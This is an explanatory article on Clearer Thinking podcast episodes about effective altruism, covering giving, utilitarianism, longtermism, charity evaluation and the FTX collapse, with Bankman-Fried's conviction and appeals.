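# The Clearer Thinking podcast on effective altruism, longtermism and the collapse of FTX

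## What is the Clearer Thinking podcast, and which episodes deal with effective altruism?

Clearer Thinking is an interview podcast that Spencer Greenberg has hosted since 2020. Guests have talked about string theory, obsessive-compulsive disorder and nuclear power, and most episodes have little to do with charity. But Greenberg keeps returning to effective altruism (EA) and the community around it. EA is the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. One of the community's largest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Two episodes discuss the collapse at length.

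Greenberg is close to the movement but is not one of its officials. He is a mathematician by training and founded SparkWave, a company that starts businesses with a social purpose. According to the forum post *ea aligned podcast with spencer greenberg*, he has spoken at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference. Clearer Thinking says that a guest on the podcast usually brings four ideas to discuss with him.

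In a few episodes, Greenberg instead invites people who seriously disagree about something to work out together why they disagree, without trying to win over the audience. Episode 118, Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), was the fourth of these. Its guests were Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that broadly follows EA methods, and Michael Nielsen, a researcher in quantum computing and open science who had just published an essay on the movement's merits and faults. When Greenberg asked at the end what they really disagreed about, Nielsen said he didn't know. Nielsen is a friendly critic, so the episode doesn't present the most hostile case against EA.

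### How much to give, and how to use it

The conversation began with a definition from Nielsen's essay, much like the one above. Cotra thought it broadly fair but wanted to separate two questions. The first is how someone with a given amount of money or time for improving the world, such as $10,000 or a 40-hour working week, can do the most good with it. EA has distinctive and worked-out views on this. The second is how much money or time to set aside, which Cotra sees as a more personal matter and which people who call themselves effective altruists answer very differently. Greenberg added that EA is also a community, which neither question captures.

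Later Cotra put the point as arithmetic:

total good done = resources given × good done per unit of resources

Someone who tries to maximise the total good they do will try to increase both the amount they give and the good done per dollar. They can nearly always give a little more, so they have no natural stopping point, and this leads to extreme altruism. Someone who fixes the amount in advance, say at 10% of income, and then tries to increase only the good done per dollar has a limit on how much they give. They can spend an evening comparing malaria charities and still go out to dinner without guilt.

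Nielsen's worry was about the people who feel guilty at dinner. Greenberg read out two cases from the essay. Nick Cammarata recalled that in early 2016 an inner voice turned every purchase into a fraction of a life that the money could have saved, and that most effective altruists who heard about it at the time found this reasonable. The other case was Julia Wise, whose story the philosopher Peter Singer tells in *The Most Good You Can Do*. Wise once decided that having children would be immoral, because they would take too much of her time and money. Her father said the life she was planning did not sound like a happy one, and she answered that her happiness was not the point. She later realised that the decision was making her miserable. (Greenberg added that he was fairly sure her views had changed since.)

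Greenberg offered a thought experiment for listeners who found this baffling. If you could save someone's life for the price of an ice cream and bought the ice cream instead, there would be something horrifying about that choice. If a few thousand dollars given to the right charity saves a life, the choice looks much the same at a higher price, and a person who sees it that way faces it with every large purchase.

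Nielsen granted that people get out of this state, but it bothered him that a clear principle leads them into it and they then have to find their own way out with help from friends, because no large organisation explains how to get out as clearly and compellingly as the movement explains the principle.

Cotra acknowledged the distress, which she had been through herself. She used to be vegan and frugal for the same sort of reasons, but gave up both. She now thinks that most of the good she can do will come through her career, and that agonising over small expenses would get in the way. But she denied that the pressure is fundamental to EA's intellectual project. She argued that much of it is a selection effect, because only people who already care a great deal about helping others will think so hard about how to do it, and they tend to feel that they should give a lot. They are also the most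 visible. Others follow the argument, give 1% or 5% of their income each year to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and leave it at that.

Selection can't be the full explanation, though. Later in the episode, Cotra guessed that without EA she would have found a job she liked well enough, been a lot more relaxed, and accomplished a lot less. If she is right, EA made her push herself harder, as well as attracting someone who was already driven. Nielsen had imagined the reverse and concluded, to his own surprise, that as an effective altruist he would have been much happier and done significantly less good. Two guesses about hypothetical lives are weak evidence, but they suggest that EA's effect varies a good deal from person to person.

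Nielsen pointed to the Mormon Church as an example of an institution that limits what it asks of its members, in this case a tithe of 10%. People who trust the church can pay that and feel at ease. If it had asked for as much as possible, he thought, members might lie awake wondering whether to give another 1%, or whether to stop having children. Cotra replied that EA has a close equivalent in the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise 10% of their income, and that many of them are comfortable with it. Limits are less clear for careers, but the EA organisations whose policies she knew encouraged normal working hours and generous holidays, and she had never felt pressure from Open Philanthropy to work more.

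Nielsen and Cotra disagreed more about whether a principle could do this. Nielsen thought one might exist, but Cotra doubted that any philosophical principle could be strong enough, and thought that people have to negotiate with themselves. She compared self-discipline to the Laffer curve, on which raising the tax rate increases revenue up to a point and then reduces it. Similarly, people who push themselves a little do more, but those who push too hard lose the will to do anything. She also described how she used to sort her motives into altruism and selfishness. She had to count phoning her parents or sitting with a depressed friend as selfish because it wasn't impartial, even though it was often no fun at all, and she came to resent this. Now she says that she has many values and that the utilitarian one only sometimes guides what she does. By the end, Nielsen wondered whether a moderate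 amount of tension might be a good feature of EA.

Cotra's separation holds up, because accepting EA's way of comparing charities doesn't commit anyone to giving everything away. But the separation gives no reason to stop at 10% rather than 30%. A more effective charity is better because each additional life saved matters, and a larger donation is better for the same reason. Cotra said part of her feels that a further life matters as much after 10,000 as it did before.

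### Four terms

*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, which is more than a grant that is certain to save five. Cotra told Greenberg that maximising expected value is core to EA, but she meant an attitude of caring about the number of beings affected and not avoiding risk for its own sake. Explicit calculations were rarer at Open Philanthropy than she had expected when she arrived.

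*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one producing the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian who can relieve either a friend's pain or the equal pain of two strangers will help the strangers. In Clearer Thinking's *Utilitarianism and Its Flavors* (2021), the philosopher Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, took the theory apart into three claims:

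- What is right depends only on what does the most good.
- What is good depends only on what is good for individual sentient beings.
- Some account of wellbeing fixes what is good for them, whether that is feeling good, getting what they want, or a longer list of things that make a life go well.

The first claim comes in versions that differ on breaking rules for a good cause. An act consequentialist does whatever will have the best results in the case at hand, even if that breaks a generally useful rule. A rule consequentialist sticks to the rules that would have the best results if people followed them.

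Greenberg had called himself a utilitarian as a young adult but had since stopped. He pressed Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, with the case of a hermit whose life contains, on balance, neither happiness nor suffering. If someone kills the hermit painlessly, the sum of wellbeing does not change. Beckstead agreed that the killing is intuitively a big deal and that utilitarianism has trouble explaining why. He said he had once been a diehard utilitarian but had retreated to the narrower claim that utilitarian reasoning is the right guide when people are trying to help others impartially, by means that are conventionally acceptable and violate nobody's rights. He found it hard to say exactly what defines those rights beyond convention. He also thought that most good ways of helping the world don't require much lying or promise-breaking, which describes what is usually true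 but doesn't prohibit either.

*Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. For example, a lawyer might stay at a corporate firm and give away half her salary instead of joining a charity's staff.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is one example. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained that the definition goes beyond extinction because a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable totalitarian regime would also destroy humanity's whole future. The Black Death, which by Ord's figures killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, does not qualify, because Europe recovered. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six,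 which he said was a best guess, and the chance from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one in 10,000 per century.

### The episodes

These are the main episodes on EA up to April 2024, with the question at the centre of each.

- Episode 10, October 2020, with the writer Uri Bram: how far should donors trust a respected charity evaluator? *Education and Charity* (2020) includes a critique of GiveWell.
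- Episode 42, May 2021, with Nick Beckstead: what is utilitarianism, and when should people reason with it?
- Episode 46, May 2021, with the researcher Stefan Schubert: why do people give to less effective charities? In *EA Efficacy and Community Norms* (2021) Schubert described experiments in which he and his colleagues told people that a charity with high overheads did more good than one with low overheads. Some still chose the low-overhead charity, so ignorance is only part of the answer.
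- Episode 59, July 2021, with Toby Ord: which risks threaten humanity's whole future, and what would reduce them?
- Episode 65, August 2021, with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: can people become more moral without loading themselves with guilt? *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* (2021) makes a good companion to the dispute between Cotra and Nielsen.
- Episode 96, March 2022, with Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell: why is it so difficult to know whether a charity works? *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022) also covers GiveWell's very short list of recommendations.
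- Episode 118, August 2022, with Cotra and Nielsen: what is good about EA, and what isn't?
- Episode 121, September 2022: how much weight should the long-term future get?
- Episode 133, November 2022: what happened at FTX?
- Episode 154, April 2023, with Joey Savoie: should you start a charity? *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (2023) also takes up the conditions under which expected value theory breaks down.
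- Episode 206, April 2024, with the philosopher Will MacAskill: *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) The title is the question.

Michael Plant, founder of the Happier Lives Institute, has been a guest on the podcast twice. In the first episode, he and Greenberg asked why EA researchers had paid so little attention to people's own reports of how happy they are. In the second, from September 2025, they discussed what donors should do with charity comparisons based on such reports.

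Greenberg has continued to invite guests from in and around the movement. In June 2024, Garrison Lovely discussed EA from a socialist perspective in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024). In August 2025, the philosopher Tyler John tried to persuade Greenberg of utilitarianism in *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), in a discussion that included what is wrong with simply maximising expected value. That same month, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, discussed economic growth and advanced AI in *The most important century* (2025).

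Most of the remaining episodes are about giving and careers. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, discussed how donors can do more good with the same money in *Can you do 100x more good?* (2025). Devon Fritz returned to the topic of earning to give in *How to use your career to help the world* (2026), discussing when a high-paying job does more good than direct service. In January 2026 the podcast released a conversation with the economist Dean Karlan about American foreign aid, recorded live at an Effective Altruism Global conference in New York, and one with the philosopher Jeff Sebo about ending industrial animal farming. In March, Marcus Davis of the research group Rethink Priorities discussed whether very different kinds of good can be compared at all in *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026). None of the questions that Clearer Thinking published with these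 2025 and 2026 episodes mention FTX.

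## How should people choose causes, and should the long-term future come first?

People who set aside money or time to improve the world still have to decide which problem to spend it on. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks almost everyone overlooks the very large group of people who haven't been born yet. He had just published a book about them, *What We Owe the Future*, when Greenberg interviewed him for episode 121 of Clearer Thinking, *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022).

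### The case for longtermism

MacAskill starts from the claim that future people count, and that being born later doesn't make someone's suffering matter less. He allows that we may owe something extra to people alive now, because we have relationships with some of them and have benefited from others' actions, but he thinks future people still have very significant moral worth.

There may also be a vast number of future people. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humanity about 700,000 more. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation that spread beyond it might last for billions or even trillions. MacAskill said that even on some of the most conservative estimates, future people outnumber those alive today by 1,000 to one.

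Finally, some of what people do now predictably affects those lives. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity can't come back from it. Someone who stops a terrorist from releasing a doomsday virus raises the chance that there will be humans in a billion years. MacAskill also thinks advanced AI could let a regime keep its values in force indefinitely, though he granted that this argument needs more steps.

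The book defends a weak form of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future should be one of the key priorities of our time. *Strong longtermism* holds that it should be the top priority. MacAskill told Greenberg that the strong view was more likely than not true, but that even the weak one would change a great deal, since society spends almost nothing on the coming centuries.

Greenberg had asked online for objections, and one person was terrified by the idea of people today dictating humanity's future, and asked what would have happened if people 500 years ago had been able to do that to us. MacAskill shared the worry but thought it counted in favour of longtermism. He argued that a war, an engineered virus or a badly handled technology could eliminate humanity's future options whether or not anyone intends it, so people may have to act now to leave later generations a choice.

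### Why MacAskill isn't sure of the strong version

MacAskill gave three reasons for doubt. Perhaps nobody can predictably affect the very long term. Perhaps ethics is about acting virtuously, respecting constraints and treating the people close to you justly, rather than increasing an impartial total of good. If so, strong longtermism would lose much of its motivation, although the weak form might survive on other grounds. Or perhaps civilisation will always face some risk of extinction.

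The last of these is easy to put into numbers. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the expected length of the future is one divided by that risk:

1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years

A yearly risk of only 0.1% shortens the expected future from millions of years to about a thousand. Even then, if the population stays at its present size and people live to 80, about a dozen times as many people as are alive today would live in that time, which is more than enough for weak longtermism.

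Continuing risk is a bigger problem for the strong version of longtermism. Suppose humanity removes all of this year's 0.1% extinction risk, but the risk returns to 0.1% next year. The gain is a 0.1% chance of another thousand years, or one expected year. If the risk instead fell to one in a million after this year and stayed there, the same effort would gain a 0.1% chance of another million years, or a thousand expected years. Reducing risk now is worth an astronomical amount only if humanity has a fair chance of eventually becoming very safe.

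MacAskill thinks it has, because a mature civilisation with advanced technology might deliberately keep its risk very low. The argument doesn't depend on certainty, since even a 1% chance of reaching the one-in-a-million level adds about 10,000 years to the expected future. But he accepted that there might be structural reasons, unknown to him, why no civilisation can become that safe.

### Tiny chances and made-up numbers

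Many people suspect longtermists of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Philosophers call the problem with this reasoning *Pascal's mugging*. If a large enough payoff can outweigh any improbability, then someone could get you to hand over your wallet by promising a big enough reward, however implausible the promise.

MacAskill said he would not be promoting longtermism if it rested on a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of saving 10^60 people. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should be even more impressed by a still smaller chance of an infinite payoff, and he didn't see many people founding seminaries to work out how best to produce heaven on earth. But he thought that the actual risks were nothing like so small:

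- a third world war in his lifetime: 20%, maybe one in three
- artificial general intelligence that leads to very rapid technological progress: one in three or more
- an existential catastrophe from such AI: something like 10%
- a pandemic that kills everyone and ends civilisation: about 0.5%

These are one philosopher's guesses from September 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since. He also didn't make clear whether the 10% was the overall chance of an AI catastrophe or the chance if such AI arrives. If it was the latter, the overall chance would be about 3%. Still, all four guesses are higher than one in 1,000, and people wouldn't board a plane with that chance of crashing.

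Greenberg agreed, but said that the problem comes back when one person asks what difference they can make. He asked what probability a random effective altruist should put on stopping World War III. MacAskill suggested thinking about groups. If a committed group of 10,000 people could cut the risk from 20% to 18%, each member's share would be a reduction of two in a million. People act on smaller chances than that. By MacAskill's figures, wearing a seatbelt for one mile has about a one-in-300-million chance of mattering, and people do it anyway because it takes almost no effort.

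Greenberg didn't think the cases were alike. Seatbelt figures come from real data on crashes, whereas a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a world war is a hunch that somebody has typed into a spreadsheet. Very made-up probabilities made him uncomfortable, and he found it reasonable to prefer a believable one-in-a-hundred chance of doing something smaller. But devoting one's life to the long shot would make sense to him too, and he wasn't confident which choice was right. (MacAskill's other comparison was with joining a protest. Greenberg thought most protests useless, and MacAskill could offer only one study of Tea Party rallies, to which he gave a one-in-three chance of replicating.)

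MacAskill treated the worry about made-up numbers as separate from Pascal's mugging, and it is the better objection. He said it wasn't at all insane to choose the more robust option, even when the speculative one has the higher estimated value. But he cautioned that people who always do so will never work on anything hard to measure, including policy for technologies at an early stage, when policy might do the most good.

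### Does anyone find out whether it worked?

A charity that hands out food can see that children have eaten, and one that distributes bed nets can count malaria cases. It is less clear how someone trying to improve the next million years could find out whether their work is succeeding. Greenberg added that the most concrete longtermist projects, such as preparing for pandemics, are good on almost any view, while those that only a longtermist would support tend to be vague.

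MacAskill replied that the bed-net charity is in a similar position. The people it saves go on to pay taxes, build things, eat meat and have children, and the effects continue for centuries. If most of what matters lies in the future, the charity knows that it reduced malaria but not whether it made the world better overall.

Greenberg wasn't persuaded, and he had the stronger argument here. Leaving for the dentist five minutes late may also change the course of history, by altering who meets whom. But nobody has reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so its expected value is zero. If the distant effects of bed nets are equally unpredictable, they cancel out too, leaving only the immediate benefit of saving a child from malaria. MacAskill accepted that this was a different criticism, about whether anyone can predict long-term effects at all, and fell back on extinction as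 the case where they can.

Greenberg and MacAskill hardly disagree about extinction. Greenberg thinks preventing it should be a priority even for people who care only about the short term, and MacAskill said it should be one even if nobody cared about their grandchildren. So longtermism has less effect on whether the world should prepare for the next pandemic than on how much it should give up to do so.

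### The optimizer's curse

Greenberg distrusts big spreadsheets, especially those with more than about 15 variables, because he usually finds an assumption in them that he thinks is wrong. MacAskill offered him a more formal reason for distrust, the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose a donor is comparing ten projects, each of which really does 10 units of good per dollar. The donor doesn't know this and has to estimate. The estimates are unbiased, but each contains a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them fall between 7 and 13. The donor then picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be worth

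10 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 14.6

The donor expects 14.6 and gets 10. Each estimate was reasonable on its own, but the project that looks best is usually one whose estimate happened to err on the high side.

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). In their simplest case, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are equally good, and the best-looking one appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. With 30 options, the gap is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect is weaker when some options really are much better than others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected their numbers. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among charities that were not equally good 10,000 times and found that the estimate for the top-ranked charity was typically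 about 25% too high.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards what projects of that kind usually achieve, and the noisier ones further. Suppose such projects average 10, with a standard deviation of 3. A speculative project with an estimate of 20 and a typical error of 6 falls to 12. A well-studied project with an estimate of 16 and a typical error of 2 falls only to about 14, so it becomes the better choice.

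MacAskill wondered when to stop adjusting. If you cut a cause's advantage from ten times to five because you know you reason badly, perhaps you should cut it again because you also reasoned badly about the cut. He thought one cut was probably enough. On Smith and Winkler's method it is, because the adjusted figure already allows for the error. But it is hard to know how large the errors are and what similar projects usually achieve. For preventing World War III, for example, nobody has a list of past attempts to compare against.

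The curse isn't automatically a reason to spread money around, either. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction shrinks the gaps between them but leaves the order unchanged, so the best-looking project is still the best bet. MacAskill's point was that smaller gaps matter once returns diminish. A cause that is ten times better than the next can absorb far more money before the next one catches up than a cause that is only slightly better.

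### How uncertain are the measured charities?

Six months earlier, Elie Hassenfeld had described much the same pattern at GiveWell. He told Clearer Thinking that his staff's estimate after a week of looking at a programme is almost always much higher than their estimate three months later. Selection and simple optimism each explain some of this. A programme may need 50 things to go right, and someone doing a quick calculation assumes that they all will. Even if each has a 98% chance, all 50 go right only 36% of the time.

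GiveWell's recommendations are less certain than many donors believe. Deworming pills are cheap, and one randomised trial with about 3,000 children found that those who received them earned much more many years later. GiveWell could find no fault in the trial, but it is a single study with a surprisingly large result. Hassenfeld's best guess was that deworming probably has little effect, but he still considered it a good bet because the effect might be huge.

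Vitamin A supplements have far more evidence behind them, but it conflicts. As Hassenfeld remembered the figures, about seven trials in the 1980s and 1990s found that the supplements cut child deaths by 25%. Then a very large trial in India found no effect. Perhaps Indian children were less deficient, the pills never reached them, or conditions had changed since the earlier trials, but GiveWell still has to settle on one estimate of the effect.

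Greenberg's distinction between real numbers and made-up ones is a matter of degree, though the difference is large. People can dispute the vitamin A evidence, for example, but it comes from actual trials.

### Newton, Turing and a handful of funders

In episode 118, Michael Nielsen went further and doubted that calculations could find the most valuable work at all. An effective altruist deciding whether to fund Isaac Newton in the 1660s would have seen a theologian and alchemist with no project that anyone could make sense of. In 1935, Alan Turing was working on an esoteric problem in the foundations of mathematics, and he couldn't have estimated the value of a theory of computation because nobody yet knew what a computer was. Even when a project has a clear goal, its main benefit may lie elsewhere. Nielsen suggested that the physics laboratory CERN may have done the most good by giving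 rise to the World Wide Web, which no one would have included in the case for funding it.

He had seen this in his own career. When he began working full time on open science around 2006, he talked to funders but had no story that made sense to them, or even to himself. He thinks expected value calculations suit projects whose possible outcomes people already understand well, and that much of the most important work in history wasn't like that.

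On Clearer Thinking, Ajeya Cotra agreed that people hadn't chosen most of history's great successes by calculating expected value. But she argued that if Newton and Turing did so much good, even someone who only wants to do the most good should want a rule for finding more people like them. She asked what a funder should do instead of calculating expected value. Nielsen said he didn't know, as he had never been a funder.

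Newton and Turing are famous because their hunches paid off, while many other alchemists in the 1660s had hunches that didn't. The examples show that a funder who relied on calculation would miss some enormous successes, but not that a funder who backed hunches would find more of them for the same money. Greenberg suggested going through historical cases and asking how an EA analyst would have judged them at the time, though he and Nielsen both saw that it would be hard to ignore what happened next.

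Nielsen's other complaint was that a few organisations decide what counts as effective for everybody else. A few years earlier, the effective altruists he met had often worked on cash transfers or spent time on programmes in Africa. Now they were much more likely to say they worked on AI safety. He inferred, half in jest, that the movement must have been wrong either then or now, and said that centralisation makes such mistakes serious because so many people switch causes together. He also knew people who could get EA money only for projects they thought were a worse use of their talents than the ones they wanted to do.

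Cotra answered that different causes can deserve support at the same time, and that people who change their minds usually believe the new cause was always the better one. She said the community had become centralised because a few very rich people were convinced by EA and hired staff whose judgement they trusted, not because the community had chosen it. She named Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, "and later Sam Bankman-Fried".

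But she conceded much of Nielsen's point. She said that so few people and institutions controlled so much of the money that there was a huge possibility of important blind spots. She thought people in the movement took Open Philanthropy's opinions too seriously, and she was uncomfortable with how large a share of the funding it supplied. To address this, she wanted more funders with slightly different views.

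The episode came out on 20 August 2022, less than three months before FTX failed. Cotra was worried that funders would overlook good projects, not that a funder might turn out to be a fraud, so her concern shouldn't be counted as a prediction of the collapse. Bankman-Fried, as a newer source of money with his own staff, was the kind of extra funder she was asking for.

### How far to act on a best guess

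Greenberg would rather see people divide their efforts among many important problems than put everything into the one that currently looks best, because what looks best is likely to change. People who worried about humanity's future once thought nanotechnology was the great danger, and few do now. He also knew effective altruists who tried to do the single most important thing, changed their minds every six months about what it was, and accomplished nothing. He suspects that some of the philosophical questions involved are too hard for humans, at least for now.

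Greenberg had put a financial version of this argument to Hassenfeld. Venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail and make their money on the rare one that returns 100 or 1,000 times the investment, so they invest in many. Greenberg asked why donors shouldn't do the same if a few charities are vastly better than the rest. Hassenfeld replied that an investor can see which company became Google and put more money into it, but a donor often can't tell which charity worked, even afterwards. Greenberg pointed out that some investors fund only the earliest stage and still do well.

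Suppose that one charity in 100 does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the others do one unit each. A donor who gives equally to all of them gets about 11 units per dollar. A donor who picks one at random and gives it everything has the same expected result. Spreading donations reduces the risk, but it raises the expected good only if somebody finds the best charity and gives it more.

The same problem affects MacAskill's proposal. He compared the movement to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. One sensible rule is to play the machine that seems best most of the time and otherwise try others at random. For EA, he suggested putting about 75% of its effort into what people think matters most, still spread over a number of causes, and 25% into open exploration. Exploration can turn up new arguments and causes, but it can't test them the way a gambler tests a machine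 by seeing what it pays out, because on MacAskill's own account of feedback, nobody gets to see the long-term results of what they do.

Greenberg asked what happens when someone equally smart says the figure should be 25% instead of 75%. He didn't know how to settle that, and preferred to let the split emerge from people working on what they find convincing, enjoy and are good at. MacAskill didn't want anyone giving orders either. He also distrusted extreme comparisons, because if helping people now has even a thousandth as much influence on the long-term future as a project aimed directly at it, the project can't be 10 billion times better. He thought he had been right to build up Giving What We Can from 2009 instead of devoting himself entirely to research into humanity's future, partly because doing very well in one area can help another.

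Both men think people are deeply ignorant about these questions, but towards the end MacAskill suggested that their real disagreement is over how to respond to that ignorance. Greenberg concludes that individuals should follow their own answers, and is reluctant to push his own best guess on anyone. MacAskill thinks ignorance is itself a reason to fund research, build up resources that will be useful whatever it finds, keep humanity's options open, and favour things like preventing war, which would be good in almost any future.

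Greenberg was still arguing about this in *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026), a Clearer Thinking episode with Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities. When a spreadsheet and his intuition disagree, he wants to go back and forth between them until he understands why, without assuming that the spreadsheet is right. Davis agreed that models are often wrong and didn't want anyone to follow one blindly. He was also sympathetic to splitting a large budget among moral theories in proportion to how likely each seems, so that a foundation 50% confident in utilitarianism would allocate half the money on utilitarian grounds. But he didn't think anyone could avoid acting on a best guess. A donor who refuses to write one down still has to give the money to something, and the guess behind that choice is harder to check.

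## What do the episodes say happened at FTX, and why did Bankman-Fried do it?

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research traded cryptocurrency for its own profit, while FTX, which opened in 2019, was an exchange where other people could trade it. Customers gave FTX their money to hold, and billions of dollars of it went to Alameda without their knowledge. When customers asked for their money back in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay.

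### The collapse

Greenberg covered the story almost at once. Episode 133, Clearer Thinking's *The FTX catastrophe* (2022), came out on 29 November and opens with a 50-minute timeline. The show notes list dated news reports and tweets, which give this sequence:

- 2 November: CoinDesk, a news site, reported on a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, which showed how blurred the line between the two companies was. A large part of Alameda's wealth was in a token that FTX had issued itself. Customers lost confidence and began to withdraw their money.
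- 8 November: Binance, a rival exchange, offered to rescue FTX.
- 9 November: Binance backed out. Bankman-Fried deleted tweets in which he had told customers that their assets were fine.
- 10 November: The staff of the Future Fund, the branch of his foundation that paid for work on the long-term future, resigned.
- 11 November: FTX filed for bankruptcy, and more than $600 million drained out of it in an apparent hack.
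- 13 November: Reuters reported that at least $1 billion of customers' money was missing.

Investors had valued FTX at $32 billion, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics site at the University of Texas. (Will MacAskill, speaking from memory, said $40 billion.)

Bankman-Fried calls FTX's collapse a run on the bank. McKay (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*, quoted him saying so again in October 2026. In episode 206, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill explained why the comparison fails. A bank lends out its deposits, so even a sound bank can run short if everyone withdraws at once. An exchange should keep what its customers deposit, and Bankman-Fried had assured people on Twitter that FTX did. A rush of withdrawals could therefore only expose money that was already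 missing.

### The courts and the customers

Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, senior figures at Alameda and FTX, soon pleaded guilty to fraud, as did Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Bankman-Fried went to trial, and a jury convicted him on seven counts in late 2023. In 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence. He had complained that the trial judge wouldn't let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the judges said this was no defence, because he had defrauded his customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it.

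He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. He argued that jurors shouldn't have heard about victims' losses and that the order to forfeit about $11 billion is an unconstitutional "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's reply was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). In late October the court's docket listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

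Customers have recovered more than people expected in 2022, at least in dollar terms. FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of payments, about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. EconoTimes put the total so far at 105% of customers' approved claims. But the bankruptcy procedure values each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022. Someone whose coins were worth $10,000 that day gets $10,500, even if the same coins would now sell for $30,000. FTX is still resolving disputed claims, so some people may be waiting for money. MacAskill's statement that over a million people lost money, in some cases most of their savings, dates from April 2024, before these payments.

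### The guests and their ties to FTX

After the timeline, Greenberg interviewed five people for episode 133. The longest interview, about 48 minutes, was with Byrne Hobart, who writes the finance newsletter The Diff and used to work at a hedge fund. Vipul Naik, a mathematician, ran data science at a drug discovery company. Maomao Hu led quantitative research at Zerocap, an asset manager. Marcus Abramovitch was a managing partner of a cryptocurrency hedge fund with ties to EA, and also led a community of effective altruists trying to build wealth to give away. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was president of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

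The episode covered what had happened, whether most people had missed early warnings, what anyone could have done differently, and how the collapse would affect EA. All five guests spoke nearly a year before the trial, so they had none of its evidence.

By episode 206 the evidence was public, but the guest, MacAskill, was much closer to the events. He says he was probably the first person from EA to meet Bankman-Fried. They had lunch in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student thinking about his career and MacAskill was giving talks that covered earning to give. Bankman-Fried later donated to two organisations MacAskill had co-founded. When news of FTX's success spread in early 2021, MacAskill got in touch to ask whether he still planned to give his money away. From January 2022 MacAskill advised the Future Fund, unpaid and part-time, on strategy and hiring. He also praised Bankman-Fried on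 podcasts as a successful example of earning to give. He estimates they met one on one about half a dozen times, and says they never spent time together as friends.

Greenberg had met Bankman-Fried a couple of times and thought he was very smart, quick and overconfident. He had also interviewed Bankman-Fried about cryptocurrency on the podcast, before anyone accused him of a crime.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

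Alameda nearly broke up in early 2018, before FTX existed. (MacAskill remembered it as 2017.) The firm had started losing money, and a group of staff told Bankman-Fried that it would collapse under his leadership. They said they would leave unless he did, and they ended up leaving. MacAskill was mostly in touch with the people who left, who told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, had no interest in management, and preferred doubling down to accepting a lower return. Both sides made accusations, and MacAskill didn't take a side. He came away thinking that Alameda might just be a folly that was going to fall apart.

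Instead it made a fortune, and some of the critics changed their minds. People who had walked out were soon trading on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there. When Nick Beckstead took over Bankman-Fried's foundation, an investor from the dispute wrote to congratulate him. Leading venture capital firms had also invested in FTX. According to MacAskill, the former staff he knew concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried, or that he had grown up.

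After the collapse, journalists reported that people had warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's account is compatible with those reports, because he had heard the complaints about recklessness himself, but he denies seeing any sign of fraud.

Greenberg also asked MacAskill about a claim that he had threatened one of the people who left Alameda. MacAskill said he was distressed to read it and had no memory of threatening anyone. The claim came from a third person, so he contacted the supposed victim. They agreed that they had had a heated conversation, though MacAskill remembers it as being about something other than Alameda. He says the other person doesn't think he meant to intimidate them. This is MacAskill's own report of the other person's view, so it doesn't settle the allegation.

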